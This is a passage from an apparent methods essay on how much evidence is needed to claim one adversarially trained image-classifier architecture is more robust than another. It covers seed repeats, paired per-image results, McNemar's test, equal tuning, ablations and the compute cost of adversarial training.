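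In a review of 85 papers on natural language processing, Bethard found that 24 compared methods by varying only the seed and another 24 used a single fixed seed. He considers both practices risky. To compare the best networks from different families, he recommends tuning the seed like any other setting and then measuring the uncertainty that comes from the test set. To compare the families themselves, he recommends varying all the settings.

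He is right about general claims. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of ConvNeXt and a transformer reversed twice as the training recipe improved. Repeating any one recipe with a hundred seeds would not have revealed this.

But training with several seeds does test the narrower claim that one design would usually beat another with this recipe and budget. Many readers want to know this because they plan to use the published recipe. It is also the claim in most controlled comparisons.

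Bethard's alternatives also have problems. An average over all settings depends on the range researchers choose. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, an unsuitable weight decay lowered a WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack by almost 6 points. A design that tolerated bad values could therefore have the higher average but be less robust once both designs were properly tuned. Its higher average would matter only to someone without the resources for tuning. Tuning the seed may help with the pretrained language models that Bethard discusses, which are very sensitive to it. It probably helps little with image classifiers, since Jordan found that lucky seeds had almost no advantage on new images.

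### Matching the evidence to the claim

The evidence that a comparison needs depends on which of three claims it is meant to support:

| Evidence | One trained network is more robust than another | An architecture does better with a stated recipe and budget | An architecture does better in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired results for each test image | Essential | Essential, for every seed | Essential, on every dataset |
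| Strong attacks, with an adapted one for unusual components | Essential | Essential | Essential, at several perturbation limits |
| Repeated runs | Unnecessary | About 15.7(s/d)² + 1 per design | Several at each size and budget |
| Equal tuning | Unnecessary | Essential, unless the claim is only about one shared recipe | Essential |
| Several training budgets | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Essential |
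| A second dataset | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Essential |
| Ablation (removing or replacing one part at a time) | Unnecessary | Only if the claim credits a particular part | Only if the claim credits a particular part |
| Independent replication | Useful, by rerunning the attack | Useful, by retraining both designs | Essential |

Bouthillier and colleagues agree that their method doesn't apply to the first kind of claim. If someone else has already trained the networks, the only remaining source of variation is the test data.

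Ablations need the same care as the main result. Krishnamachari warns against the common practice of running them with one seed in one setting. He also notes that replacing a part with a simpler alternative is a stricter test than removing it. For example, researchers might replace a new kind of layer with an ordinary one of the same size, since removing it would also shrink the network.

The modified WideResNet-70-16 leads the plain one by 38 images. The claim that this trained network is more robust than the plain one lacks only the number of images on which the two disagree. AutoAttack is probably strong enough for this comparison, because both networks consist of ordinary components and had adversarial training.

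The leaderboard provides much weaker support for the claim that the modified design does better with this recipe and budget. It includes only one run of each network, and the recipes may not match. A proper test would take 3 to 11 runs of each network, depending on the true spread between seeds.

The 38 images hardly matter for the general claim, because Peng and colleagues' other comparisons on three datasets and two other teams' results on deep, narrow networks are better evidence. We still need an equally thorough search for good settings for each architecture, and a comparison at several training budgets using the same code. The existing evidence makes a general advantage plausible, but we can't tell from it how large the advantage would be with a new training recipe.

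Some researchers collect most of this evidence in one study. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested networks that predict quantities such as air pollution from sensor readings, some of which were faulty. They used four datasets and tried up to 40 settings for every combination of dataset, architecture and training method. They compared each architecture trained with a given method to the same architecture trained without it, and repeated both the search for settings and the training with three seeds.

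The extra seeds changed which conclusions the results supported. Training on simulated faults reduced the harm from faults with every seed on one dataset, but on two other datasets it helped with some seeds and hurt with others. RevIN, a normalization method, made networks more sensitive to faults with every seed on every dataset.

Windmann and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on clean data, because a user can't know in advance which sensor will fail. This would not suit a study of adversarial robustness. Pang and colleagues' weight decay experiment showed that tuning image classifiers on clean images can miss a large loss of robustness. If the claim concerns a known attack, researchers should choose settings by accuracy on validation images under that kind of attack.

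### The objection from cost

Picard observed in 2021 that reporting a single run had become common practice in computer vision. For adversarial training, the usual reason is cost.

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to each image and then smooth it with a filter before a WideResNet classifies it. They report a gain of 0.6 points over the previous best result on CIFAR-10, but say that adversarial training took too much computation for them to report standard deviations for their WideResNets. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster kind of adversarial training, also limits most experiments to three seeds because of the computation required, and has only one run on a 100-class version of ImageNet for the same reason.

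The objection is serious for large networks. A 2,000-epoch run of a large WideResNet would take about 80 days on four processors, if Debenedetti and colleagues' training time is scaled up in proportion to epochs. Eleven runs of each design would take almost five years on the same processors. Few university groups can do that to check a gap of 0.38 points.

The high cost of training limits what a team can find out, and so what it can reasonably claim. A single run is no more informative when repeating it would be expensive. Some groups do manage a few repeats. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, reports the mean and standard deviation over three runs for its main experiments.

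When a defense can weaken an ordinary attack, running a stronger attack on one network is a better use of the budget than training with ten new seeds. Stalder and colleagues use random noise when the network classifies an image, which can have this effect. Their smallest WideResNet had an accuracy of 67.24% under standard AutoAttack and 62.36% under a version that averages over the noise. The difference of 4.88 points is about eight times the gain they claim for their best network. Without the filter and noise, the small network's accuracy was 58.28% under standard AutoAttack, so it still did better with them, but the stronger attack cut the apparent gain by more than half.

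### Cheaper ways to get better evidence

The most obvious way to save compute is to repeat the experiment with small networks. With the same number of training images, the compute needed to train one pair of WideResNet-70-16s could train about 45 pairs of WideResNet-28-4s, enough to detect a gap of about 0.18 points if s = 0.3. Experiments with small networks can also serve as the pilot study that Colas and colleagues recommend.

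However, the gap may change with network size. Peng and colleagues' modified design beat its baseline by 3.45 points at one size but only 1.31 at a larger one, with the same number of epochs and synthetic images. A precise result for small networks could therefore be a poor guide to large ones. Repeated runs at two or three small sizes would show whether the gap is shrinking, and a single pair of large networks could then test the prediction from those runs. Stalder and colleagues did report standard deviations for a small network, EfficientNet-B0, where noise and filtering together beat noise alone by 11 points under one attack. That gain is much too large to be seed variance, but those networks had no adversarial training, so it is weak evidence about the 0.6 points.

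Another option is to train both designs with the same seeds and analyse the differences. If r is the correlation between the scores of two designs that share a seed, the number of pairs needed, before any correction for small samples, is

$$n\approx 15.7\,(1-r)\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed. For different architectures, however, the correlation may be close to zero, because the same seed can't give them the same initial weights if their layers have different shapes. Pairing can then do harm when there are very few runs, although Bouthillier and colleagues say it does none. In a t-test on three pairs, the average difference has to exceed 4.30 standard errors to be significant, compared with 2.78 for two separate groups of three.

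Sharing a seed also doesn't guarantee that two designs are trained on the same data. If one network uses more random numbers than the other, the two training runs soon get different images and crops. Krishnamachari solves this by generating the shared random choices once and using a separate random sequence for each method's internal choices. For adversarial training, the shared choices would be the order of the images, the augmentation and the selection of synthetic images.

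Releasing the result for every test image takes little extra work or storage. AutoAttack already determines whether the network still classifies each image correctly, and 10,000 yes-or-no answers take up 1.25 kilobytes. With these files, anyone could count the images on which two networks disagree and apply McNemar's test without downloading the weights or repeating the attack. If teams released a file for each seed, others could also estimate v, the part of the uncertainty that comes from sharing one test set.

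A team without the resources for any of this can still make a narrower claim. Peng and colleagues' leaderboard result would support a sentence such as "One run of our design scored 71.07% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for one published run of the plain design; we have not measured the variation between seeds." This is less impressive than announcing a more robust architecture, but it is accurate, and the next team can see from it that the variation between seeds still needs to be measured.
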